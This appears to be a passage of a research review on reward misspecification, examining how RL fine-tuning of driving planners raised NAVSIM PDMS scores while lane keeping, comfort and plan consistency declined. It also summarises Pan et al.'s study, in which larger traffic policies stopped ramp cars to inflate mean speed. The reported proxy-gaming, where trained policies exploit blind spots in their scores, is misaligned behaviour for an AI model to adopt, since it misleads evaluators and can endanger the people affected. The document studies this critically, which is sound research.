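ReCogDrive's training includes some protection in the form of a second loss term, which pulls the planner back towards its imitation-trained version. But the team chose the weight of this term that gave the highest PDMS. They used 0.01, which scored 89.6 out of 100, over 0.1, which kept the planner closer to imitation but scored 88.6. A stronger pull might have preserved more of the original lane keeping, but PDMS could not have shown this benefit.

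The June 2025 version of the paper claims that RL produces "safer, more stable, and more comfortable trajectories". Its main results list only the PDMS terms. After RL, compliance with the drivable area rose from 95.1 to 97.8 per cent and progress from 81.1 to 83.5, while comfort fell from 100 to 99.8. These numbers give some support to the claim about safety but none to the claim about comfort. The original comfort check is also a poor test of comfort, because only 0.14 per cent of plans failed it across all the planners and scenes that Zhu and colleagues evaluated.

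The Qwen Team and Huazhong University of Science and Technology took more care over smoothness in *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), adding two small penalties to the imitation loss to discourage jitter and abrupt changes in acceleration. The reward in the RL stage is PDMS for NAVSIM scenes, plus a term that favours staying close to the recorded human trajectory. According to Zhu and colleagues, the PDMS part weights progress, time to collision and comfort at 6, 4 and 2 instead of the usual 5, 5 and 2, so it favours progress a little more than the benchmark does.

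The Qwen-Drive team also noticed that adding independent noise to each point of a plan mostly produces jitter, so they explored with six smooth wave shapes that bend or stretch the whole trajectory. This probably helps explain why heading jitter rose so little, from 0.48 to 0.55 rad. But the planned speed became much less even. Average peak acceleration rose from 0.67 to 1.65 m/s², and peak deceleration from 0.66 to 1.88 m/s². The human figures were 0.37 and 0.43 m/s². One possible reason is that the loss for the RL stage drops the two smoothness penalties. Another is that exploration changes plans far more along the road than across it, about 1.7 m versus 0.26 m per step.

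Smooth exploration alone does not guarantee smooth driving, as DiffusionDrive shows. In *DiffusionDriveV2*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025) started from version 1's imitation-trained weights and used rewards that penalise unsafe plans. They also found that independent noise made paths jagged, so they scaled each whole trajectory by one random factor lengthwise and another sideways. Version 2 nonetheless has the highest jitter in the table, more than three times that of version 1. Zou and colleagues report 91.2 PDMS and 85.5 EPDMS out of 100, close to the scores that Zhu and colleagues measured. Their headline results include EPDMS, which counts lane keeping, but don't show that lane keeping fell.

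### Consecutive plans stop agreeing

The largest losses are in extended comfort, which Zhu and colleagues measured with the official two-stage test, using 450 original scenes and 5,462 synthetic (computer-rendered) ones. They could not include DiffusionDrive because it needs lidar data, which the synthetic scenes lack.

| Planner (imitation → RL) | Extended comfort, original scenes | Extended comfort, synthetic scenes | Combined EPDMS | 95% interval for the change in EPDMS |
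|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.764 → 0.329 | 0.688 → 0.310 | 0.278 → 0.270 | −0.038 to +0.019 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.769 → 0.204 | 0.680 → 0.153 | 0.263 → 0.255 | −0.035 to +0.018 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.813 → 0.342 | 0.647 → 0.351 | 0.303 → 0.306 | −0.021 to +0.027 |
| NoRD | 0.604 → 0.653 | 0.525 → 0.563 | 0.178 → 0.257 | +0.048 to +0.112 |

ReCogDrive-8B passed this check in about three out of four original scenes before RL and in one out of five afterwards. ReCogDrive-2B and Qwen-Drive end up close to the 36.0 per cent of PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner whose successive plans were very inconsistent in the original benchmark paper.

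The combined score shows no supported change for these three planners, though the intervals leave room for a modest gain or loss. But training did improve other components of the score, such as ReCogDrive-2B's compliance with the drivable area, which rose from 0.827 to 0.907 in the original scenes. A reader who saw only the combined score would conclude that RL had made little difference, when it had made the planner better at staying on the road and much less consistent.

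Extended comfort may also explain why the gains from RL disappeared in this test. When Zhu and colleagues rescored plans for the same 450 scenes without that term, RL raised the EPDMS of ReCogDrive-2B, ReCogDrive-8B and Qwen-Drive by 0.077, 0.060 and 0.062. In the first stage of the official test, the changes were 0.000, −0.015 and −0.003. Extended comfort has 2 of the 16 points in the weighted mean, so its fall could directly lower the three planners' scores by up to 0.055, 0.071 and 0.059, which is roughly as much as the gains that vanished. Zhu and colleagues point out that the planners also saw computer-rendered images in the official test instead of recorded ones, which may have contributed.

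Extended comfort can explain why two findings seem to conflict. In *DriveFine*, Dang and colleagues report that training diffusion planners on PDMS significantly lowers EPDMS, which they compute with extended comfort included. Zhu and colleagues find small gains in their first table, which leaves it out. The two reports are not wholly independent, since both examine released planners from the same small group. But Dang and colleagues have no obvious motive to find fault with ReCogDrive, because its lead author is also an author of *DriveFine*.

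*DriveFine* also shows how easily a published comparison can hide the loss. Its PDMS table gives ReCogDrive a drivable-area score of 97.8, the figure after RL. Its EPDMS table gives ReCogDrive a drivable-area score of 95.2 and an extended comfort of 86.5. ReCogDrive's drivable-area score before RL was 95.1, so the EPDMS row probably describes the imitation-trained version. If so, a reader who combines the two tables would credit one planner with both the safety gained from RL and the consistency it had before.

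### A missing term and an outweighed one

PDMS omits lane keeping, so the 0.058 drop in ReCogDrive-2B's lane-keeping score does not directly affect its reward during training or its PDMS afterwards. PDMS also omits driving direction, which got worse for both sizes of ReCogDrive.

EPDMS counts lane keeping, but ReCogDrive-2B's score still rises by 0.019 after RL even though its lane keeping gets worse. In the single-stage rescoring, lane keeping accounts for 2 of 14 points, so the decline lowers the score by at most about 0.008. Driving direction and history comfort also fall slightly, but gains on the other terms outweigh these declines. The broader score reduces the apparent benefit of RL, from 0.042 to 0.019 for ReCogDrive-2B and from 0.029 to almost nothing for DiffusionDrive.

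These EPDMS results come from planners trained on PDMS or something close to it. They are evidence that a total score can hide a loss in one of its terms, but not that a planner would give up lane keeping if it were rewarded for it during training. Testing that would require training a planner on EPDMS itself.

Plan-R1 is closer to that kind of test because its reward includes comfort, though only as a pass-or-fail term. It is a planner for nuPlan, where it drives for 15 seconds and makes a new plan ten times a second. Tang and colleagues first trained it on expert driving, then used RL with rules for safety, comfort and traffic law. In the weighted part of its reward, comfort is worth 2 of 10 points, time to collision 5, speed-limit compliance 2 and progress 1.

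| Plan-R1 (imitation → RL) | Other traffic replays the recording | Other traffic reacts |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan closed-loop score | 0.855 → 0.889 | 0.810 → 0.877 |
| Average peak forward or backward jerk (m/s³) | 0.765 → 0.901 | 0.845 → 1.051 |
| Comfort pass rate | 0.999 → 0.997 (not supported) | 0.996 → 0.987 |
| Heading jitter of plans (rad) | 1.780 → 1.546 | 1.437 → 0.899 |

The score rises, but so does average peak jerk, by 18 per cent when other traffic replays the recording and 24 per cent when it reacts. Comfort is marked pass or fail, which allows jerk to rise below the limit, and the pass rate hardly changes because even the higher average is only about a quarter of the 4.13 m/s³ limit. The planner also improves in some respects. Its plans become less jittery and more consistent with one another, and the car stays on the road more often. Some of the extra jerk may come from less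 hesitant driving, which passengers might welcome.

### The planner that improved

NoRD was also trained on PDMS, and almost every measure improved. Its scores for lane keeping, history comfort, driving direction and extended comfort rose, and its jitter fell.

Zhu and colleagues explain the result by NoRD's weak starting point. Its imitation-trained version scored only 0.738, so it had more room to improve. Consistent with this, RL raised the share of its plans that avoided both at-fault collisions and leaving the road from 81.7 to 92.3 per cent. Among those plans, average progress barely changed, and the plans as a whole were slightly slower and shorter. NoRD seems to have gained mainly by making fewer serious mistakes, which did not require steering less steadily. It was still far from the point, described in the previous section, where improving one quality must worsen another.

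Although NoRD's lane keeping improved during RL, its final rate of 0.827 is below those of ReCogDrive-8B, Qwen-Drive and DiffusionDrive v2, which all lost lane keeping during the same kind of training. *NoRD* (2026) reports a PDMS of 85.6 and presents data efficiency as the main achievement, so it does not claim to have solved the loss of lane keeping. Another round of training on the improved version would better test whether NoRD resists the loss or hadn't reached it yet.

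NoRD's design may also have helped. It builds its plans from a fixed vocabulary of trajectories derived from human driving, so training can change which trajectories it selects but not the trajectories themselves. ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive, by contrast, can output any sequence of points. Zhu and colleagues give the vocabulary as a possible reason NoRD's gains also held up in their later closed-loop tests, but say that confirming this would require comparing versions of the planner with and without the vocabulary.

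*DriveFine* offers evidence that a weak start doesn't fully explain the losses in lane keeping and comfort. Its planner also produces plans from a fixed vocabulary, but the entries are coordinates 5 cm apart, which humans did not supply. It scored 86.7 PDMS after imitation, about the same as ReCogDrive. Training on PDMS raised its score to 90.5. Dang and colleagues report that lane keeping, extended comfort and driving direction stayed stable or improved slightly. They attribute the losses in diffusion planners to a weak connection between the planner and the language model, which lets the planner exploit the reward and lose what it had learned. This is plausible, but their experiments compare whole systems that differ in many other ways.

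One of those differences is the advantage formula. DriveFine subtracts the group average from the reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a tiny gain in progress has only a tiny effect. ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive do divide by it. DriveFine also trained for one pass through the data with a penalty for moving away from its starting policy, while ReCogDrive trained for ten passes. Any of these differences could explain why DriveFine kept its consistency. None of these papers changes them one at a time in a single planner to measure the effect on lane keeping or extended comfort.

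### How much would a passenger notice?

In a 3.5 m lane, a car 2 m wide can be half a metre off centre, the limit for lane keeping, and still be 25 cm from the line. Many of the extra failures may therefore be cars that drive noticeably to one side but stay in the lane, though a pass rate can't distinguish them from cars that leave it. The increases are also small outside ReCogDrive. DiffusionDrive v2 fails in about one extra scene in 50, and Qwen-Drive in about one in 80. Qwen-Drive's lane keeping showed no significant change in two smaller sets of difficult scenes.

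The jitter figures show a larger change, but they describe the requested path, before the controller smooths it. For ReCogDrive-2B, the average peak acceleration in the requested path rises from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s² after RL, while the peak forward or backward acceleration of the simulated car rises only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s². A passenger might still notice the change in the car's motion, particularly on a fast road, where ALF's hand-written comfort reward treats braking at 1.2 m/s² as uncomfortable.

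Some of the requested plans are plainly bad, however. ReCogDrive-2B's plans moved forward and then doubled back by more than 5 cm in 14 of the 12,146 test scenes before RL and in 522 afterwards. The 8B version's plans did this in only 64 scenes after RL but had nearly as much jitter, so doubling back cannot account for most of the rise in jitter. Low speeds may account for some of it, because a shift of a few centimetres can greatly change the measured direction of a car that is barely moving.

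DiffusionDrive shows the clearest loss in the simulated ride, with its failure rate on history comfort rising from 1.6 to 10.9 per cent. The scorer applies this check after the controller's smoothing, so the extra failures mean that the simulated car itself moved in ways that broke a comfort limit.

No one rode in a car during these tests or rated the rides, and the limits for comfort and consistency are engineering choices that may not match what passengers dislike. Zhu and colleagues also did not train any planners themselves. Their intervals cover variation between scenes and drives, but they tested only one released checkpoint per planner for each training method, and the losses might have been larger or smaller with another training run.

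The comparisons don't include RL on the same planner with a reward that covers lane keeping and consistency, so they can't separate two explanations. The planner may have given up a smooth, centred line because that earned a higher score, or RL may have disturbed the line at random and the score provided no incentive to restore it. Zhu and colleagues' smoothing experiments favour the second explanation for much of the jitter, since removing most of it from DiffusionDrive v2's plans hardly changed the score.

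## Why does the score fail to register the loss?

In one test scene, DiffusionDrive v2 planned a path that visibly weaves from side to side, and the plan scored 0.979 PDMS. Version 1's plan for the same scene scored 0.874, and the human driver's path scored 0.878. A plan can reach any of these scores only if it passes every pass-or-fail check in PDMS, so the weaving did not lower the score, and the whole difference must come from progress. The formula implies that the weaving plan made 95 per cent of the progress that PDMS counts as attainable, against 70 per cent for version 1 and 71 per cent for the human.

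Zhu and colleagues, who published this case, write the score of a requested plan u as four operations, one inside the other:

S(u) = G(h(m(T(u))))

In the first step, execution (T), the controller steers the simulated car along the requested path. NAVSIM uses a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), which balances closeness to the path against the size of its steering and acceleration commands, so it tends to smooth out a jagged path. Measurement (m) then computes quantities such as distance covered and peak jerk from the simulated motion. The subscore mapping (h) converts each quantity into a subscore, and aggregation (G) combines the subscores into PDMS.

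The motion that remained after the controller tracked the weaving plan stayed within the comfort limits, so the plan got full marks for comfort. PDMS has no term for the shape of the path, so the weaving itself could not lower any other mark.

### How the sensitivity becomes zero

Let D be a measured quality, such as peak jerk, and let c = h(D) be its mark. Where these functions are smooth, the chain rule gives the effect of a small change in D on the score:

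∂S/∂D = (∂G/∂c) × h′(D)

∂G/∂c is how much the total score changes per unit change in the mark, and h′(D) is how much the mark changes per unit change in the quality. If either is zero, the quality can get slightly worse without affecting the score.

The factor ∂G/∂c is always zero for a quality that the formula omits. For comfort in PDMS, it equals NC × DAC × 2/12, which is one-sixth for a plan that passes both gates and zero for a plan that fails either. The score of a plan that leaves the road therefore gives RL no information about comfort.

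The factor h′(D) is zero wherever a small change in the quality doesn't change the mark. A pass-or-fail mark changes only at the limit, so h′(D) is zero everywhere else. This is why the 2.55-second lane change in the earlier example got the same comfort mark as the five-second one.

### Driving against traffic for free

To test omission, Zhu and colleagues built pairs of plans that differ in a quality PDMS leaves out. One plan follows the centreline of the route. The other keeps the same speeds but runs 1.75 or 3.5 m to one side, which takes the car into an oncoming lane. They kept only pairs in which both plans passed the collision and drivable-area checks, made progress within 0.1 m of each other, and received identical scores for time to collision and comfort. They also used the map to confirm the direction of each lane.

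This left 42 pairs from 37 scenes. The wrong-way plans travelled an average of 8.80 m against traffic, and their mean PDMS differed from that of the correct plans by 0.000019. If driving direction had been a gate in PDMS, as it is in EPDMS, the wrong-way plans would have scored 0.797 lower on average.

The selection guarantees that the two scores are close, so the experiment confirms what follows from the formula but doesn't show that planners drive this way. The small decline in driving direction that both sizes of ReCogDrive showed after RL is better evidence that they do.

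### Ties for the top score

The score's formula includes comfort, but only 0.14 per cent of plans fail the comfort check. Zhu and colleagues found that, in a set of difficult scenes, the comfort quantity closest to its limit reached only about a third of that limit on average, both for the two versions of DiffusionDrive and for the human driver. A typical plan could therefore become much rougher and still pass.

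NAVSIM's motion model always records a lateral acceleration of zero, so every plan passes one of the six comfort checks, the limit on lateral acceleration. If the scorer derives jerk from the recorded acceleration, the check on total jerk probably misses sideways jerk too. The benchmark would then discourage violent lane changes even less than the earlier calculation suggested, because that calculation assumed a working limit on sideways jerk.

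These flat regions produce many ties. DiffusionDrive v2 chooses from a pool of candidate plans, and Zhu and colleagues scored 800 candidates in each of 450 difficult scenes. In 274 scenes, several candidates tied for the highest PDMS, about 147 on average. Heading jitter within these ties ranged from 0.43 to 7.29 rad, and peak lateral acceleration in the requested path from 0.98 to 6.29 m/s². Scoring the same candidates with EPDMS still left ties in 269 scenes.

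The progress term contributes to the ties, although it looks continuous. A plan usually gets full marks for progress if it travels at least as far as the rule-based reference plan. If neither plan covers more than five metres, it gets full marks as long as it passes both gates. In slow traffic, a smooth plan and a jerky one can therefore both score 1.

Replacing the pass-or-fail comfort mark with a continuous one removes some of this flatness. Zhu and colleagues tried three continuous marks on fixed plans from DiffusionDrive. Version 2 stayed ahead of version 1 under all three, but marking each plan by its worst comfort quantity reduced the lead by 35 per cent on one set of scenes and 25 per cent on another. A continuous mark still measures the ride after the controller has smoothed it.

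### What the controller removes

Zhu and colleagues tested the controller's effect by editing plans before execution. For DiffusionDrive v2, they replaced each interior point of a plan with the average of itself and its two neighbours, and left the endpoints unchanged. This removed 70 per cent of the heading jitter on one set of difficult scenes and 74 per cent on another. The edit moved points by about 0.4 m on average, but mean PDMS changed by only −0.003 and +0.007, and both intervals include zero.

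Qwen-Drive's unevenness is mainly in its speed, so the edit evened out the speed by moving points along the existing path, without changing the path's length or the speeds at either end. For the policy after RL, this cut the largest planned rate of change in speed from 2.46 to 1.31 m/s², while mean PDMS fell by 0.0002.

These edits show that the complete scoring process hardly responds to large changes in the request, but they don't separate the controller's contribution to this insensitivity from that of the thresholds. The first edit also left the requested headings unchanged, so the process might respond differently to a planner that produced smoother positions and headings together.

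A passenger feels the car's motion rather than the requested path, so a jagged plan may not matter if the controller smooths it. Qwen-Drive supports this objection. RL more than doubled its average requested peak acceleration, but the simulated car's peak acceleration fell from 0.32 to 0.28 m/s², slightly below the human drive's 0.32. Simulated braking became harder, rising from 0.41 to 0.53 m/s², but stayed gentle. Zhu and colleagues accept that a planner and controller working well together "is not itself a benchmark failure".

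A jagged plan is harmless if the car's own controller smooths it as well as the test controller does, the planner can handle the situations that follow, and no other software relies on the requested path. Under those conditions, a jitter penalty would lower the score for something passengers don't feel.

The controller doesn't remove all the roughness. The scorer computes both history comfort and extended comfort from the simulated motion, and both still fell in some planners after RL. A controller that followed the planner's output more closely would pass on more of the roughness.

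The car may also stray from its planned path. For DiffusionDrive, the largest gap between the planned and simulated positions grew from an average of 0.58 m in version 1 to 1.24 m in version 2. Any other software that checks the planned path for clearance would then be checking a path the car won't follow. RL doesn't always widen this gap, since Qwen-Drive's shrank from 0.61 to 0.56 m.

Smoothing works best on quick movements that cancel out. A controller can't remove a steady error in the plan, because it is designed to follow the plan. In *LaWanle*, a benchmark of turns at junctions, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that a wrong plan held for half a second inside a junction moved the car by at most 0.1 m but turned it by 3 to 6 degrees, which was enough to make some otherwise successful turns fail.

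### When the planner keeps driving

Zhu and colleagues used the simulator from *World Engine* (2026) to see how execution affects a planner that keeps replanning. The simulator reconstructs recorded scenes in three dimensions and renders new camera images as the car moves.

They ran each planner on 288 difficult scenes, chosen because another planner had failed on them. Each run lasted four seconds, with a new plan every half second, while the other traffic moved as it had in the recording. They executed the plans in two ways. In the tracking condition, the LQR controller drove the simulated car. In the playback condition, the simulator placed the car exactly where the plan put it half a second later, at the speed the plan implied. Each planner's first plan was identical in both conditions.

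| Planner | Tracking controller, before → after | Change | Direct playback, before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 → 0.798 | +0.218 | 0.688 → 0.452 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.628 → 0.786 | +0.158 | 0.690 → 0.490 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | +0.136 | 0.787 → 0.398 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | +0.186 | 0.516 → 0.672 | +0.156 |
| TOAD | 0.843 → 0.916 | +0.073 | 0.761 → 0.854 | +0.093 |

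The scores are closed-loop PDMS, and the changes are calculated from unrounded values. For the first four planners, "before" is the score following imitation and "after" is the score following RL. TOAD leaves an existing planner's weights unchanged and searches for a trajectory with a high predicted score while the car is driving, so "before" is the score without the search and "after" is the score with it.

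RL helped both sizes of ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive under the tracking controller and harmed them under playback. The intervals exclude zero for both the gains and the losses. NoRD and TOAD improved under both conditions.

The reversals involve serious failures, such as leaving the road. Under playback, Qwen-Drive left the road in 26 scenes before RL and 111 afterwards. Under the tracking controller, the count fell from 66 to 27. The average comfort mark was at least 0.97 in every condition, including the one where Qwen-Drive left the road in more than a third of the scenes.

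Playback carries out any request exactly, even one that a real car couldn't follow, so the losses under playback don't predict how these planners would behave on a road. The gains under tracking also don't guarantee good driving with a different controller.

The choice of execution method is also easy to overlook. *World Engine* describes a simulator that uses an LQR controller, but Zhu and colleagues found that the released program uses playback by default. A team would conclude that RL had badly damaged ReCogDrive if it ran the program unchanged, but that RL had helped if it used the LQR controller.

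### How planned slowdowns turn into acceleration

A separate test with Qwen-Drive suggests that the reversal requires replanning. When Zhu and colleagues made the car follow its first plan for the whole run, switching from tracking to playback changed the RL version's score by only −0.005 (interval −0.035 to +0.024).

When the planner was free to replan, it kept replacing planned slowdowns with higher speeds. Suppose the car's current plan predicts 8 m/s in half a second and 7 m/s in a second. Playback moves the car forward half a second and sets its speed to 8 m/s. A new plan that matched the old one would now predict 7 m/s in half a second. If it predicts 10 m/s instead, the car speeds up by 2 m/s rather than slowing by 1 m/s.

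Zhu and colleagues separate the two parts of this change. Let h be the half-second between plans, vₖ the car's speed when it makes plan k, and v̂ₖ(r) the speed that plan k predicts r seconds later. Under playback,

vₖ₊₁ − vₖ = [v̂ₖ₋₁(2h) − v̂ₖ₋₁(h)] + [v̂ₖ(h) − v̂ₖ₋₁(2h)]

The first bracket is the change intended in the old plan, −1 m/s in the example. The second is the new plan's revision for the same moment, +3 m/s.

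In an earlier playback run with 287 scenes, 82.6 per cent of the RL version's plans predicted a slowdown between half a second and one second ahead. But each new plan raised the predicted speed for the same moment by 2.18 m/s on average. All seven revisions were upward in 196 scenes, compared with one scene for the imitation version. In the matched test, the average upward revision was 2.17 m/s under playback and 0.58 m/s under the tracking controller. This may be because the tracked car accelerated less than planned, so the next plan started from a lower speed.

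At one junction, the RL version sped up from 4.9 to 17.1 m/s in four seconds and left the road. The imitation version first stopped, then took 12 seconds to cover about the same distance and stayed on the road. Zhu and colleagues chose this case from scenes where RL had improved the open-loop score but reduced the closed-loop score to zero, so it shows the mechanism rather than typical behaviour.

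ReCogDrive had a different problem. Some of its plans moved forward and then back. For the 8B version after RL, only 2 of 286 first plans doubled back by more than 5 cm, but over complete playback runs 35.4 per cent of plans did, up from 7.6 per cent before RL. Testing only the first plan would have missed almost all of these reversals.

### What is still unknown about the reversal

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the tracking controller suppresses variations in the plans that cause trouble under playback. This fits the results, but they have not shown which variations matter. To test the idea, they would need to remove particular variations from the requests while the planner keeps replanning, and see whether the reversal disappears. Qwen-Drive's speed revisions have also not been shown to cause its lower score.

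The results also don't show that training favoured jagged plans because the controller would hide the jaggedness, and they don't explain why NoRD and TOAD avoided the reversal. TOAD's penalties on discomfort and on straying from the original plan may have protected it, but neither this nor the role of NoRD's vocabulary has been tested.

Rendered images are an unlikely explanation, at least at the start of a run. Replacing recorded images with rendered ones lowered Qwen-Drive's score by similar amounts before and after RL (0.079 and 0.071). The planners could still respond differently to images from places the recorded car never visited.

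The matched test covers only four-second runs in difficult scenes with traffic that does not react. In earlier playback tests with reacting traffic, RL also lowered the scores of ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive, while NoRD and TOAD improved. Those tests did not include a matching run with the tracking controller.

### Do high open-loop scores predict good driving?

How well an open-loop score predicts closed-loop driving depends on which planners are compared. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for eight planners tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. The rank correlation between NAVSIM's score, PDMS, and Bench2Drive's closed-loop driving score was 0.90, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Only three of the 28 pairs of planners changed order. The older measure, distance from the recorded human path, had a correlation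 of −0.36 over seven planners, which is not statistically significant.

This is good evidence that PDMS can distinguish weak planners from strong ones, and it is consistent with the correlation of 0.89 that Cao and colleagues found for the two-stage test. But it doesn't support the comfort term, because all eight planners scored at least 99.9 out of 100 on it. Wang and colleagues got the same correlation of 0.90 from NC × DAC × EP, without comfort or time to collision. Bench2Drive's driving score doesn't include comfort either, so the two benchmarks' scores could correlate perfectly even if neither reflected a rough ride.

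SafeDrive's rank differed most between the two tests, at third on PDMS and fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to cautious driving, which they say triggers penalties for going too slowly. This is doubtful because their version of the Bench2Drive test reports slow driving separately, and two of the planners that moved ahead of SafeDrive in closed loop had made less progress on NAVSIM. Closed-loop scores also vary by about five points between runs of the same planner, which could explain some changes in rank but not all of SafeDrive's drop.

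A correlation across eight different planners also doesn't show what happens when a team trains one planner to raise its score. *World Engine* comes closer to showing this because it compares several kinds of further training for one planner. It counts a run as a success if the planner completes four seconds in a difficult scene without colliding or leaving the road.

| Further training | Open-loop PDMS, common scenes | Open-loop PDMS, rare scenes | Closed-loop success, rare scenes (%) | Closed-loop progress, rare scenes |
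|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.64 | 47.14 | 73.66 | 46.71 |
| Recordings of common scenes | 87.69 | 49.36 | 69.63 | 51.02 |
| Recordings of rare scenes | 88.51 | 59.20 | 73.35 | 51.86 |
| Synthetic replays of rare scenes | 82.61 | 62.69 | 87.20 | 32.49 |
| Full World Engine method | 88.95 | 59.83 | 88.89 | 47.66 |

Training on common scenes raised both open-loop scores but lowered closed-loop success by four percentage points, or about 12 of the 288 scenes. Training on recordings of rare scenes raised the open-loop score on rare scenes by 12 points but didn't improve closed-loop success. The full method, in which the planner is trained in simulation with varied traffic, improved every measure in the table. So open-loop and closed-loop performance can rise together, but an open-loop gain alone doesn't show that closed-loop performance has improved. These results have no published uncertainty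 intervals, so the 12-scene decline is weaker evidence than the lack of improvement from training on rare scenes.

Like NoRD, this planner chooses from a fixed vocabulary of trajectories. Its results suggest that such a vocabulary alone is not enough to make open-loop gains carry over.

A closed-loop measure can also miss a loss. The replay-trained planner's success rate rose by 13.5 points while its progress fell by almost a third, because a slow car that avoids a crash for four seconds still counts as a success.

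### Turns that look easy on NAVSIM

The gap is larger in ordinary turns. Gao and colleagues took 269 turns from three photorealistic closed-loop simulators and scored each separately. Four released planners with NAVSIM scores between 88.6 and 91.7 EPDMS succeeded in 86 to 95 per cent of NAVSIM's turn samples. In closed loop, the same planners passed only 9 to 68 per cent of the turns, depending on the planner and simulator, even though the closed-loop rule for passing was more lenient. Recorded human drives passed 88 to 100 per cent.

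NAVSIM scores were also a poor guide to which planner turned best. DrivoR, with a PDMS of 93.7, passed 13 per cent of the turns in the AlpaSim simulator, while another planner, garage, had a PDMS of 88.6 and passed 54 per cent. Garage's developers had reported results on AlpaSim, and their familiarity with it may explain part of the difference. On Odyssey, which none of the planners' developers had used, the two were much closer, at 38 and 41 per cent.

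This gap comes from the situations in the test as well as the steps from plan to score. NAVSIM tests planners only from positions at or near those that a human driver reached. A planner that can turn well from those positions may still be unable to recover from its own small errors.

Gao and colleagues tested this by rotating the car as it entered a junction. A rotation of four degrees towards the inside of the turn made garage fail 3 of 17 turns that it had otherwise passed. The same rotation towards the outside made a planner called WA-JEPA fail 14 of 44 turns. Shifting the car sideways by 5 cm had almost no effect. They also tried to correct failed turns by rotating each plan to cancel the car's heading error. These corrections rescued about half the turns, although the median correction was less than two degrees. Corrections of the same size in a random direction rescued almost none.

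Closed-loop testing can reveal these failures, but combining the results into one score can hide them. WA-JEPA and garage both scored 0.46 on HUGSIM, one of the three simulators, although WA-JEPA passed 68 per cent of the turns and garage only 51 per cent. Most HUGSIM scenarios add scripted traffic, and the score depends mainly on how planners react to it. Runs that failed at a turn accounted for only 8 to 12 per cent of the points lost.

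## Does a stronger optimiser widen the gap?

To find out what a larger network or a longer training run would do, researchers have to keep the proxy fixed and vary how strongly an algorithm can optimise it, rather than only compare a planner before and after training. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) was the first study to do this systematically. With five of its nine proxies, stronger policies did worse at what people wanted.

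### Nine faulty rewards

Pan and colleagues used four simulated tasks: controlling cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. For each task they defined a "true" reward and at least one faulty proxy for it. They trained policies on the proxy and judged them by the true reward.

They mainly varied the size of the network, by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand in the number of parameters.

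| Task | True reward | Proxy | True reward fell? | Sudden change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes, little acceleration | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | As above | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | As above | Rewards mean speed instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | As above | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
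| Epidemic | Low economic, health and political cost | Penalises health cost too little | No | No |
| Epidemic | As above | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Points, with smooth movement | Gives movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | As above | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Diabetes | Low expected cost of treatment | Rewards low health risk instead | Yes | No |

One of the four proxies with a wrong weight did harm, compared with three of the four that left out a quality or measured something else. This fits the earlier lane-change calculation, where a weight ten times too small had fairly mild effects. But nine hand-made proxies are too few to establish a rule, and the diabetes result is worse only for a patient who cares most about cost, because the larger networks used more insulin but lowered the patient's risk.

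Of the nine proxies, the one that penalises acceleration too little is the closest to a driving score that undervalues comfort. It did no harm by Pan and colleagues' measure, the true reward. But that reward is a total, so acceleration could have become harsher while shorter commutes made up for it.

### The car that never merges

In the merge task, cars from a ramp join a highway. The policy sets the acceleration of some of the cars, based on their positions and speeds and those of the cars just ahead and behind. The other cars follow a standard model of human driving.

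People want short commutes, but the proxy rewards a high mean speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp, so the highway cars no longer had to make room. Mean speed rose because the highway cars greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, but mean commute time got much worse because the people on the ramp were stuck.

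A made-up example shows how mean speed and mean journey time can both rise. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp, each with a kilometre to go. If the ramp car merges, they all travel at 20 m/s and take 50 seconds. If it waits for ten minutes, the highway cars travel at 25 m/s and take 40 seconds. The mean speed of all 21 cars while the highway cars drive past rises from 20 to 23.8 m/s, but mean journey time rises from 50 to about 69 seconds.

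Measuring speed only near the merge also did harm. Pan and colleagues compare this kind of proxy to monitoring speeds only on a city's highways, which pushes congestion onto local streets.

These policies were small networks, some with only a few dozen units per layer, and they drove in simulated traffic without cameras or path planning. The merge case shows that a more capable policy can find a bad solution that a weaker one misses, but we can't infer from it how often a modern planner will do so.

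### Other ways to be stronger

Pan and colleagues also varied training time in Riverraid, using a proxy that penalised jerky movement too little. The proxy and true rewards both rose at first, but with more training the true reward fell while the proxy reward kept rising. Larger networks had caused no harm with either Riverraid proxy, so a team that tests only larger networks could miss a problem that appears with longer training.

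In the traffic task, the researchers rounded the policy's accelerations to coarser or finer steps. Finer control left the proxy reward roughly constant and lowered the true reward. In the epidemic task, more testing gave the policy better information about infections. The proxy reward again stayed about the same, and the true reward fell slightly.

Over 30 runs of a policy, the proxy and the true reward usually had a clear positive correlation, even where training on the proxy did harm. This was true both early in training and at the end. Of the cases checked, only the merge task with mean speed as its proxy had a negative correlation. These results add to the earlier doubts about relying on the correlation between PDMS and closed-loop driving.

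### Why both rewards rise and then part

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often a true reward rises and then falls as optimisation of a proxy gets stronger. They used small artificial worlds, such as grids and trees, and made each proxy by blending the true reward with an unrelated random one. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of their experiments. That figure includes even tiny falls and depends on how they blended the rewards, so it isn't an estimate for driving.

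Their explanation is geometric. As in the result on hackable rewards, each policy is a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. All possible policies form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Each reward corresponds to a direction, and a policy earns more the further it lies in that direction.

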